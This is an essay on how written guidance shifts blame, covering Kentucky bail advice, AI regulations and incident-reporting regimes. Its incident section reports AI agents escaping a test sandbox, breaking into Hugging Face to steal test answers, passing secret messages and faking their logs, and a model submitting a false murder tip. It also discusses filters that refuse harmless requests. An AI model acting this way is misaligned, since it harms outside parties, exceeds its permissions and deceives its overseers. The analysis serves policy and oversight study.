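People who follow written guidance can point to it when things go wrong. If a patient dies after a hospital manager leaves a triage tool on because national guidance allows it, she can cite the guidance to the coroner. If the guidance had required her to switch the tool off, she could have cited it to the patients who had to wait. Guidance therefore shifts blame as well as giving advice, and its writers determine which errors people can excuse by citing it, whether or not they mean to. The best evidence that this changes decisions comes from bail hearings in Kentucky.

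### Advising judges in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer, who is a court employee, interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. Between March 2011 and June 2013, officers used the same twelve questions, such as whether the defendant had missed a court date before, to score defendants from 0 to 24. Officers could tell the judge whether the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but did not give the exact score.

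On 8 June 2011, a new state law added advice to these predictions without changing the scoring. It recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation about those at high risk. Judges could depart from the advice by giving a reason, and a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from this period to test two theories of why advice might change a judge's decision. The information theory holds that advice matters only because the judge learns something about the defendant from it. If so, the advice should have changed nothing in Kentucky, where judges could already hear the risk level. The liability theory holds that advice reduces the blame a judge bears for some mistakes, because whoever wrote the advice shares it.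 If so, judges should have become more lenient only where the law recommended leniency.

The liability theory works much like the blame threshold. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that only lenient mistakes are visible. Nobody can find out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well.

In Albright's model, a judge who sets money bail bears a cost D if the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, which happens with probability q. A judge who sets none suffers blame M if the defendant absconds or offends, which happens with probability p. The judge therefore sets money bail when

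p × M > q × D, or p > (q × D) / M

If q is 50%, D is 4 and M is 20, the judge sets money bail for anyone more than 10% likely to abscond or offend. If the advice halves M to 10, the threshold rises to 20%, and defendants whose risk is between 10% and 20% no longer have to pay, even though the judge has learned nothing new about them.

### What the judges did

Before the law, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail, meaning the judge asked for no money. Afterwards the share rose by 15 percentage points, or about 50%, with increases at every risk score from 0 to 13. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

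The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which they had previously been free to leave out. Some judges may therefore have been hearing it for the first time, which could explain part of the increase. To account for this, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those near a score of 13 got lenient bail 6.5 percentage points more often than those near 14. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, so the extra 6.2 points amount to an increase of about 40%.

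Albright then estimated how often judges had used the risk levels before the law, by comparing defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice does not. The gap between the two sides was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the advice alone explains a rise of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. The 50% figure is for a different group, all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

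The simplest evidence against the information theory comes from people arrested for minor offences who scored zero. Judges could see without a label that these people were low risk, and already gave 66% of them lenient bail. After the law, that share rose by about 15 percentage points.

The study has less than three months of data from before the law, but its evidence that the advice changed decisions is stronger than its evidence of why. Court records do not show what judges and officers discussed, so Albright inferred the judges' motives from their decisions. The April 2025 version of the abstract points to reduced liability, but judges might also have followed the advice because it was the default, or because they thought an elected legislature had the right to decide how many people to jail. In another version, Albright writes only that the results fit advice "changing the cost of certain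 decisions", which allows for these other explanations.

The advice may also have done little good. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) includes the abstract of an earlier study by Megan Stevenson of more than a million Kentucky cases. She found only a small increase in the number of people released, along with more missed court dates and more crime before trial. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

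In the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. Many of the people who no longer had to pay would presumably have found the money anyway. The advice had a large effect on judges who had started a long way from it, but the typical judge still went against it about two-thirds of the time.

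### The blame people expect

If judges followed the advice for protection, they may have overestimated how much it would give them. Ozer and colleagues found that the public blamed a judge no less for following an algorithm. The two findings are compatible because a judge decides before anything has gone wrong, based on the blame she expects, and she probably hasn't read the survey. She may also be thinking of a rival candidate or a local newspaper, whose reactions could differ from those of a representative sample of Americans.

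The source of the advice may also matter. Ozer's participants read about a judge who had followed software advice, while Kentucky's judges could point to a state law. Albright gives the example of New York judges who, according to one reporter, routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

A study of bail decisions also suggests that expected blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed. Judges had more to lose from a mistake before an election, though the defendants were presumably no more dangerous then.

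Advice can make it riskier for people to do anything other than follow it. Albright quotes a school therapist asking, about pupils whom software flags as high risk, "you're just going to let them go?" In Milwaukee, a man given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and a prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

Guidance writers should therefore expect readers to act as though the guidance will protect them, even if it won't. The effect in Kentucky may have faded because judges gradually learned that the law protected them less than they had hoped, though habit could equally explain it.

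A law can also set how much protection people get. California's SB 813 sets up voluntary audits of AI companies. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability in a later lawsuit, so a company gets some credit for an audit, but a court can still find that the company was careless. The state doesn't have to publish its criteria for auditors until May 2027, so it is too early to know whether courts will give a weak audit much weight.

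### Six rules for a clause

Guidance should name both the error of using a faulty AI tool and the error of switching off a good one. If it mentions only the harm that faulty AI can do, the hospital manager will switch her tool off even more readily than before and can cite the guidance when she does. Kentucky's law had the opposite effect because it protected judges who made the mistake they had most reason to fear. Writers should therefore work out which way their readers already lean, then protect the option that readers avoid for bad reasons. This fails if the guidance covers the second error only with a phrase about balancing safety with innovation, so it should also state who counts the false alarms and where they publish the number.

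Guidance should also give a threshold and the errors to expect from it. Kentucky's legislators recommended lenient bail for defendants with risk scores below 14, which covered 90% of them. Judges had been giving lenient bail to 32%, and matching that would have required a cutoff of 4. The same predictions were compatible with either cutoff, so the choice depended on how many people the state wanted to jail. An official told only to "act on serious risks" has to make that kind of choice alone and answer for it, and will tend to choose whatever is personally safest.

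Stating the expected error rate in guidance protects people who decide reasonably and are unlucky. If the guidance says that about 8 in every 100 people released under it will miss a court date, one missed date is not evidence against the judge, but a rate of 20 in 100 would be evidence against the guidance. Kentucky's judges heard only "low", "moderate" or "high", without the probabilities behind them. People can also get around a numerical threshold by adjusting their estimates to land on the convenient side, and an unusually large number of cases just over the line would be a sign of this.

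Guidance should give the job title of the one person who decides. If the guidance is only that "the organisation should consider" switching a tool off, a committee will discuss it and nobody will decide. Naming someone backfires if they have no real choice, like the triage nurse with six seconds per patient. The named person needs the authority to choose either option, enough time, and a deputy for nights and holidays.

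Organisations should have to show what a measure achieved, for example with the five-step test, rather than how much of it they did. If a regulator accepts training certificates as evidence, organisations will buy them. Effects are harder to fake than activity, but a team can still pick easy tests for itself, so someone outside the team should choose the test cases.

Readers should be free to depart from the guidance if they write down their reasons. No writer can foresee every case, and if departing is forbidden, people will follow the guidance even when they can see that it is wrong. But departing should take some effort. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Saying two words on the phone is probably too little effort to make anyone reconsider.

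When only people who depart from guidance have to write down their reasons, only they leave a document that critics can pick apart, so complying can become the safer choice for them even when it is the worse decision. An organisation can reduce this asymmetry by asking for a short reason in a random sample of the cases where people complied, then comparing how both groups of decisions turned out. If some people's departures usually turn out well, as they presumably did for a few of the judges, the next version of the guidance should include what those people noticed.

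Finally, guidance should have an expiry date. Old safety rules accumulate because an official who withdraws one will be blamed if something then goes wrong, while nobody is likely to be blamed for leaving a useless rule in place. With an expiry date, somebody has to make a case for keeping the rule. This fails if renewal is a formality, or if a rule lapses and nobody knows what applies afterwards. The guidance should therefore list the figures that renewal depends on and say what people should do if nobody renews it.

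### One clause, rewritten

Many organisations worry about criminals who use AI to copy an executive's voice and ask for an urgent payment. A typical clause might read "Train staff yearly to spot AI voice fraud." It names one error, has no threshold and no decision-maker, and an organisation can satisfy it with an attendance list. It also makes the clerk responsible for hearing the difference between a real voice and a good copy, which may be impossible. A better clause would work even if the copy were perfect:

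> When someone asks by phone, voice message or video call for a payment of $20,000 or more, the payments clerk calls that person back on a number the company already had, and pays only after they confirm. The head of payments may waive the call after writing down why, but never because the request is urgent or comes from someone senior. Each month the security team makes five test calls with a copied voice. Clerks should call back on at least nine in ten of these tests. The finance office counts the genuine payments that this rule delays by a day or more, and expects about three a month. The rule lapses on 30 June 2027 unless the finance director renews it after reading both counts. If it lapses, two people must approve each of these payments.

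The numbers are invented, but a real company could estimate its own the same way. Suppose the company gets 360 such requests a year, and one in 720 is a fraud that would succeed. That is one fraud every two years. The average loss is $120,000, so without the rule fraud would cost $60,000 a year. If clerks call back nine times in ten, and every call exposes the fraud, the rule saves $54,000 a year.

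Each call costs $10 in staff time. One genuine payment in ten arrives a day late because nobody answers the phone. Each late payment costs $100 in fees and annoyed suppliers, which adds an average of $10 per call. The 360 calls therefore cost $7,200 a year.

The same figures show where to set the limit. A call saves money if

(1/720) × 0.9 × amount > $20

which is true for any payment above $16,000, so $20,000 is a sensible round number. If a late payment cost $2,000, because suppliers stopped deliveries, each call would cost $210 and the break-even point would rise to $168,000. The company would then need a much higher limit or a quicker way of reaching people. It can't know which situation it is in unless somebody counts the delays.

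The count also gives a reason to keep the rule after the next scandal. Suppose a fraudster steals $15,000 and an angry board wants clerks to call back about every payment above $500. A call about a $500 payment would cost $20 and save about 60 cents on average, assuming that small requests are fraudulent as often as large ones. The clerks would also have many more calls to make, and might start to skip the important ones.

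Over six months the security team would make 30 test calls. If clerks called back on 27 of them, the true callback rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. Even at 74% the rule would save about $44,000 a year, so the finance director would know enough to renew it. The company would need many more calls to find out whether yearly training raises the rate by a few points.

Criminals can get around the limit by splitting one $60,000 request into four of $15,000, so the rule should probably apply to the total one person requests in a week. Clerks may also work out that the test calls always come on a Tuesday. Criminals are most likely to copy the chief executive's voice, so letting the chief executive opt out would be a mistake, and the most tempting one.

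### Three published texts

The six rules also apply to texts that organisations already have to work with. New York City's Local Law 144 is written for deployers of hiring software. For developers, the European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under its AI Act. The wording here comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the part of the Code about the most advanced models. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

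California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is a useful comparison because it is binding and covers some of the same companies. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Rule | New York Local Law 144 | EU Code, safety chapter | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
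| Names both errors | No, only biased software | Barely, in an introductory principle | No, only catastrophic harm |
| Threshold with expected errors | None for bias | Measurable risk levels that each company sets, with a safety margin | Thresholds that each company sets |
| One person decides | No | Separate executives run and monitor the risks, but no single person has to decide on release | No, only "internal governance practices" |
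| Evidence of effect | Yes, audited selection rates | Yes, test results and random samples | Partly, summaries of assessments |
| Departures with reasons | No, an employer can decide silently that the law does not apply | Yes, mostly to the regulator | Yes, when a company changes its own rules |
| Expiry | New audit every year | Review at least every 12 months | Review every year |

New York's law is strongest on evidence of effect, because audited selection rates are far more informative than an employer's statement that it takes fairness seriously. But an employer can still decide, without telling anyone, that the law does not cover its software. A signed yearly declaration would require the employer to give written reasons for that decision.

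### How the European code and California's law compare

The European code is strongest in its requirements for evidence, which a company would find hard to satisfy with a training course. Before releasing a model, a company must give the EU's AI Office a report that compares the risks the model poses with safeguards in place to the risks it poses at its full abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see more than the company's favourite examples. The company must also describe the limitations of its safeguards.

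The code also handles departures well. A company may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, as long as it justifies the change. When it reviews its safety rules, it must record "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". Most of this information goes to the AI Office. The company publishes only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders will seldom be able to judge the reasons.

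Each report must also state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the company's case for releasing the model. This is better than a review date alone, because new facts can undermine the case before that date. If a company writes that its model is safe because it cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and a tester later gets the model to do so, the company has to update the report.

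The thresholds are weaker. A company must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, but it decides which levels are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees a benefit in fixing the criteria in advance, since the company then cannot relax them just before a release. That seems slightly too hopeful, because the company can update its rules if it explains how and why in a log of changes. It can also describe a risk as "moderate" instead of estimating a probability, and nobody can check that description against what later happens. The safety margin must allow for the accuracy of similar past assessments, so companies already need something like an error rate, which the AI Office could ask them to state.

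The code sensibly keeps the executive who monitors risk separate from research and product development. It divides the remaining duties among a board committee, other executives, operational managers and auditors. All of them may be useful, but after a disaster each could blame somebody else. The company must describe how it decided to release the model, but it doesn't have to name the person who decided.

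The code hardly mentions false alarms. One of its introductory principles warns against "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" while preventing biological attacks, but no commitment requires a company to count what its safeguards block. This one-sidedness may be good for decisions about whether to release a model, because investors and rivals already punish needless delay. But when a model's filters are too strict, the harm falls on people outside the company. A biologist whose harmless question the model refuses has little influence over the company, and a company that fears blame for an attack will tend to block too much. Requiring companies to estimate how many harmless requests their models refuse would correct this without weakening the rest of the code.

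SB 53 is weaker on evidence, although developers must describe how they use third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks". Moses points out that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that California does not require an audit.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and comply with them. Because breaking the rules is a violation, companies have another reason to word them vaguely. The law counters this by requiring a company that makes a significant change to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and by prohibiting materially false statements about whether the company is following its rules, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Both provisions help more if the original rules were specific enough to break.

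SB 53's best idea for other guidance writers is its rule on redactions. A company may remove trade secrets or security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Someone who uses a redaction to hide an embarrassing result therefore leaves a record that an investigator could later find.

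California may soon ask more of AI companies. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent checks and on auditors who work inside the companies. The state announced its next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed safety laws for the most powerful models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so a weak clause in one state's law could easily spread to another.

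None of the three texts sets an expiry date for itself, as opposed to the documents that companies produce under it. The people who led the drafting of the European chapter asked the European Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years. They were already worried about the AI Act's threshold, which presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 operations. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but expected hundreds of models to pass that threshold within a few years. California partly addresses this problem by requiring a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions that decide which developers the law covers, but the old definitions stay in force until the legislature acts.

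## Reporting and reviewing incidents

Even good guidance will sometimes fail, and the organisation then has to decide whom to tell. Its own staff usually learn of the failure first, and they know that reporting it will lead to questions about who approved what, while staying silent may not. An organisation that expects blame therefore tends to report late, leave out whatever embarrasses its own people, or say nothing.

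### The blame sum for a report

Suppose a company discovers that its AI system has done some harm. If it reports the incident, it takes an amount of blame R. If it keeps quiet, outsiders may find out anyway, with probability q, and the blame is then S, which is larger because the company also hid the incident. A company that cared only about blame would report when

q × S > R, or q > R / S

If reporting an incident would do a company 10 units of harm and being caught hiding it would do 50, the company reports only when it sees more than a 20% chance of discovery. Many AI incidents leave traces only in the developer's own logs, so the chance is often lower.

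Each week of silence gives the company more to explain when it does report. If that adds 1 to R every week, R is 20 after ten weeks, and the company then has reason to report only if the chance of discovery is at least 40%. S hardly grows, because a company that hid an incident for two weeks looks almost as bad as one that hid it for twelve. So a company that held back for a good reason, such as checking the facts, can end up with a stronger motive for silence than it had at the start.

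A company is often most comfortable reporting only part of an incident. Admitting what outsiders already know satisfies most of them and makes them less likely to find the rest.

A company also can't report problems it hasn't found. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies have a reason to skip a risk assessment or do it badly if only companies that carry one out have to report and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

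### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

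The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own testing. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. By then OpenAI was likely to be discovered, because Hugging Face had good reason to look for the attacker. The admission is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI does when discovery is unlikely. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

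California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four kinds of incident listed in the law require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

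Arnold and Llerena object that a company would have to determine whether its agents had been deceptive before it knew whether to report, even though a report is supposed to help answer that kind of question. The timing supports their objection, since OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow spoke (covered in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside groups found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks much like deception, though the breach might still not meet the law's other conditions.

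OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, the public learned much more about the agents' actions than about the managers'. A company trying to avoid blame would have set the same limits. However, no law obliged OpenAI to allow an outside investigation, and the information released included the unflattering fact that 700 agents had joined an attack on another company.

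By 25 August, the day before the findings came out, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, blaming a lack of safeguards for the breach (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI is an imperfect example, because it had little choice about the first disclosure, but these events would not encourage a rival to disclose an incident of its own.

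### A false tip in Philadelphia

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own tests. Anthropic found three occasions on which its models had broken into real companies' systems without Anthropic or the companies noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One company's openness thus led to the discovery of another's incidents. A company that weighs only the blame it would face for disclosing leaves out this benefit, because the benefit goes to others while the first company to disclose bears the blame.

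On 9 October, Anthropic published further cases. The best known began on 18 July, when the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the Philadelphia police's site for unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms.

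The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic called the police 81 days after the tip. It took 72 days to learn of the tip and nine more to report it, and these are different failings. The first delay suggests that the company was not watching closely what its models sent to strangers' websites, and the police have good reason to complain about that. But critics who blame a company for the combined delay penalise it for searching old records at all, because a company that never searched would have had no delay to explain.

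The tip was in a spam folder, so there was only a tiny chance that anyone would trace the incident to Anthropic. A company concerned only with avoiding blame would be expected to stay silent. Anthropic disclosed the incident anyway, which is much better evidence of candour than an admission made after the victim has gone public. Other motives may have contributed, since Anthropic markets itself on safety and was about to announce that METR's staff would work inside the company.

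Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations affected and leaves out some details. Anthropic says the organisations asked for this and that more detail could expose weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons for a narrow report, and unlike OpenAI's limits, these limits protect the victims. Anthropic had also notified each government agency involved.

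### Do officials retreat in stages?

Hood and colleagues pictured officials retreating down a staircase, from denying a problem, to admitting it but denying responsibility, to admitting both. Each step has variants. An official who denies the problem may also attack the critics' motives, and one who denies responsibility may set up an inquiry to find out who is to blame. In the exam failures in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002, officials' responses followed the general direction of the staircase but not the individual steps.

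A first announcement can mislead even when nobody denies the problem, as happened in Scotland. On 9 August, the exams authority issued a press release claiming that it had delivered the results successfully, then told a press conference that 1,200 candidates' results were missing. By 18 August it admitted that 5,000 candidates were affected, and by 20 August 16,700, about fourteen times the first figure. The authority may not have known the full number at first. In England, by contrast, the early official estimates were too high. Examiners regraded the entries of some 91,500 candidates, and only 1,945 got a better final grade.

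The researchers also doubted the common belief that officials launch inquiries to bury a problem. England's government announced the terms of its inquiry on 20 September, and the interim report came out a week later, on the day the chair of the exams authority left.

OpenAI skipped the staircase's top step, denial, by admitting at the outset that its own models had carried out the attack. Hood and colleagues allow for this where denial would be indefensible from the start, as it was once Hugging Face had published. OpenAI moved more slowly on responsibility. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. This is close to the staircase's middle step, though an honest company that didn't know the answers yet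 would respond the same way.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published a brief on the reporting laws on 18 September 2026. GovAI acknowledges that the voluntary investigations produced useful lessons, but argues that the public should not have to depend on voluntary investigations. For example, OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of the breach, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learned.

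GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column below applies each to the events of 2026.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Anthropic's duty to report the police tip would not have depended on whether the tip did harm |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test, would count |
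| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | Investigators could have looked at May, and at OpenAI's managers |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face might have known within hours whose agents it was fighting |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could have checked the logs that the agents faked against others |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | A company that found an old incident would have less to lose by reporting it |
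| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Other developers would have learned of the flaw without relying on the news |

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The recommendation to include near misses in incident reporting matters most, because they are more common than serious AI harms, which are rare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) already uses a working definition of an incident that covers both harms and near misses.

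The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an AI industry association, argues that not every anomaly or near miss should require a formal report, and that voluntary channels are generally better for finding and analysing minor ones. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, though Future of Life Institute (2025) found its use unclear.

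The Forum reasonably worries about volume. If a law penalised companies for leaving out any near miss, they would report everything, as banks do when they fear penalties. But the Forum's answer lets each company decide whether an event was minor, and the incentives all favour deciding that it was. Arnold and Llerena suggest a compromise in which a company would send a short notice soon after a serious event and fuller details later. It would report less urgent events periodically, with several companies' cases combined and anonymised. Since such reports take little work, the law can require them for many kinds of event.

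*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had already called for an agency to investigate incidents independently, drawing on the experience of other industries. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of this, but only on terms the companies agree to.

Safe harbours have been tested less in AI than GovAI's other ideas. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by the think tank IAPS, had proposed them earlier because developers hesitate to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure. Safe harbours reduce R in the blame sum. If R falls from 10 to 4, the company reports once it puts the chance of discovery at 8%. R doesn't fall to zero, because a law that waives fines can't prevent bad press, and the blame that Anthropic took over the police tip came from a statement to the press.

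California has tried confidentiality alone. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and only legislators and the governor see them, possibly with redactions. Secrecy lowers R a little, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing when a company has never reported anything. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee in the state assembly, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

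### What pilots and doctors did when they could admit mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

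The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were unlikely to report their own mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's analysts read each report, phone the pilot if they need details, and remove everything that could identify the pilot before adding the report to a public database. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received about two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

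Pilots also get limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of when they became aware, or should have become aware, of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not show that the pilot is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the previous five years.

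Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after finding the tip, so it would have met this deadline if the deadline ran from discovery. The dispute would be over whether it "should have" known earlier, and a safe harbour for AI needs a rule for deciding that. The rule could require companies to check a sample of their agents' outside actions every month, and count the deadline from the check that should have found the incident.

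There is no good estimate of how many accidents NASA's system has prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades. Reporting is voluntary, and many pilots file partly to protect themselves from penalties, so the number of reports doesn't show how often a mistake happens. Denmark gives clearer evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 it let aviation staff report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an aviation industry working group.

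Hospitals face a harder version of the problem, because a patient who learns of an error can sue. From 2001, the University of Michigan's health system looked for its own errors, told patients about them and offered compensation where it judged itself at fault, while still defending care it considered reasonable. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from before and after the change, covering 1995 to 2007.

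| Per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims for compensation | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The typical claim took 0.95 years to settle instead of 1.36, and the monthly cost of liability fell by about 59%. The programme may account for only part of this improvement, because malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years and the study had no comparison hospital. A 2018 study led by Kachalia compared Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that did not, and found that some of the adopting hospitals did better and none did worse.

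Honesty did not bring hospitals the many lawsuits their lawyers might have expected, so the risk of being honest was lower than it looked. It is doubtful that this holds for AI developers, because a hospital can apologise to one family in private, while a developer's incidents draw the attention of attorneys general and the national press.

### Where protection stops

Protection can let careless people escape accountability, but they can also escape it when incidents stay hidden. If Anthropic had never searched its records, nobody would have answered for the police tip. Protection also need not block victims' claims. Michigan's patients received money because the hospital admitted fault, and a company with a safe harbour could still have to pay for the damage it did.

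Under "just culture", an idea that the psychologist James Reason developed for high-risk industries, people should be able to report mistakes safely but should know which conduct still leads to punishment. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought the idea into American hospitals, would console people who make errors, coach those who have stopped noticing the danger of their risky habits, and punish those who consciously disregard a serious danger. European aviation law likewise withholds protection from gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts.

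An engineer who writes instructions for a web-browsing model and forgets to forbid it from submitting forms has made an error. A team that runs models on live websites every night because nothing has gone wrong so far has a risky habit, which the company should change. A manager who reads a warning that the models are sending messages to strangers and keeps the test running to meet a deadline is reckless. These judgments do not depend on how much harm followed. It helps to ask whether several other people with the same training, in the same position, would probably have done the same. If so, punishing this person will not make others in that position act more safely.

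Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote a book on just culture, argues that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn. An executive who ordered a test should not decide whether the engineer who ran it was reckless.

The analogy with pilots is limited because pilots are aboard the aircraft, which gives them a strong reason to be careful even if the FAA doesn't punish them. Shareholders face no such physical danger when their company's agents break into a system. A safe harbour for AI should therefore give individual employees strong protection and companies much less. For example, regulators could perhaps reduce, but not waive, the fine for a company that reports an incident early, and withdraw the reduction if the same failure happens again.

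### Judging a decision when the ending is known

Reviewers find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. In one, a surgeon operated on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Although the students had all the information the surgeon had, they rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when the patient lived. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

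This differs from hindsight bias, which makes people overestimate how likely the disaster was. The students knew that the risk was 8% and still judged the surgeon more harshly because the patient died. So giving reviewers the right probability is not enough to stop the outcome from affecting their judgement.

Expertise doesn't remove the bias either. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of cases, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that were "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent.

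A reviewer can reduce the bias by reading the file in the order the facts arrived and writing down a verdict before reading the outcome. This is impossible for a famous incident, because everyone knows how it ended, but the reviewer can still judge it alongside similar decisions that ended well, by the same written standard. Outcomes do provide some evidence. One death after an operation with an 8% risk is almost no evidence about the surgeon, but five deaths in ten operations suggest that the 8% estimate was wrong.

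### The review

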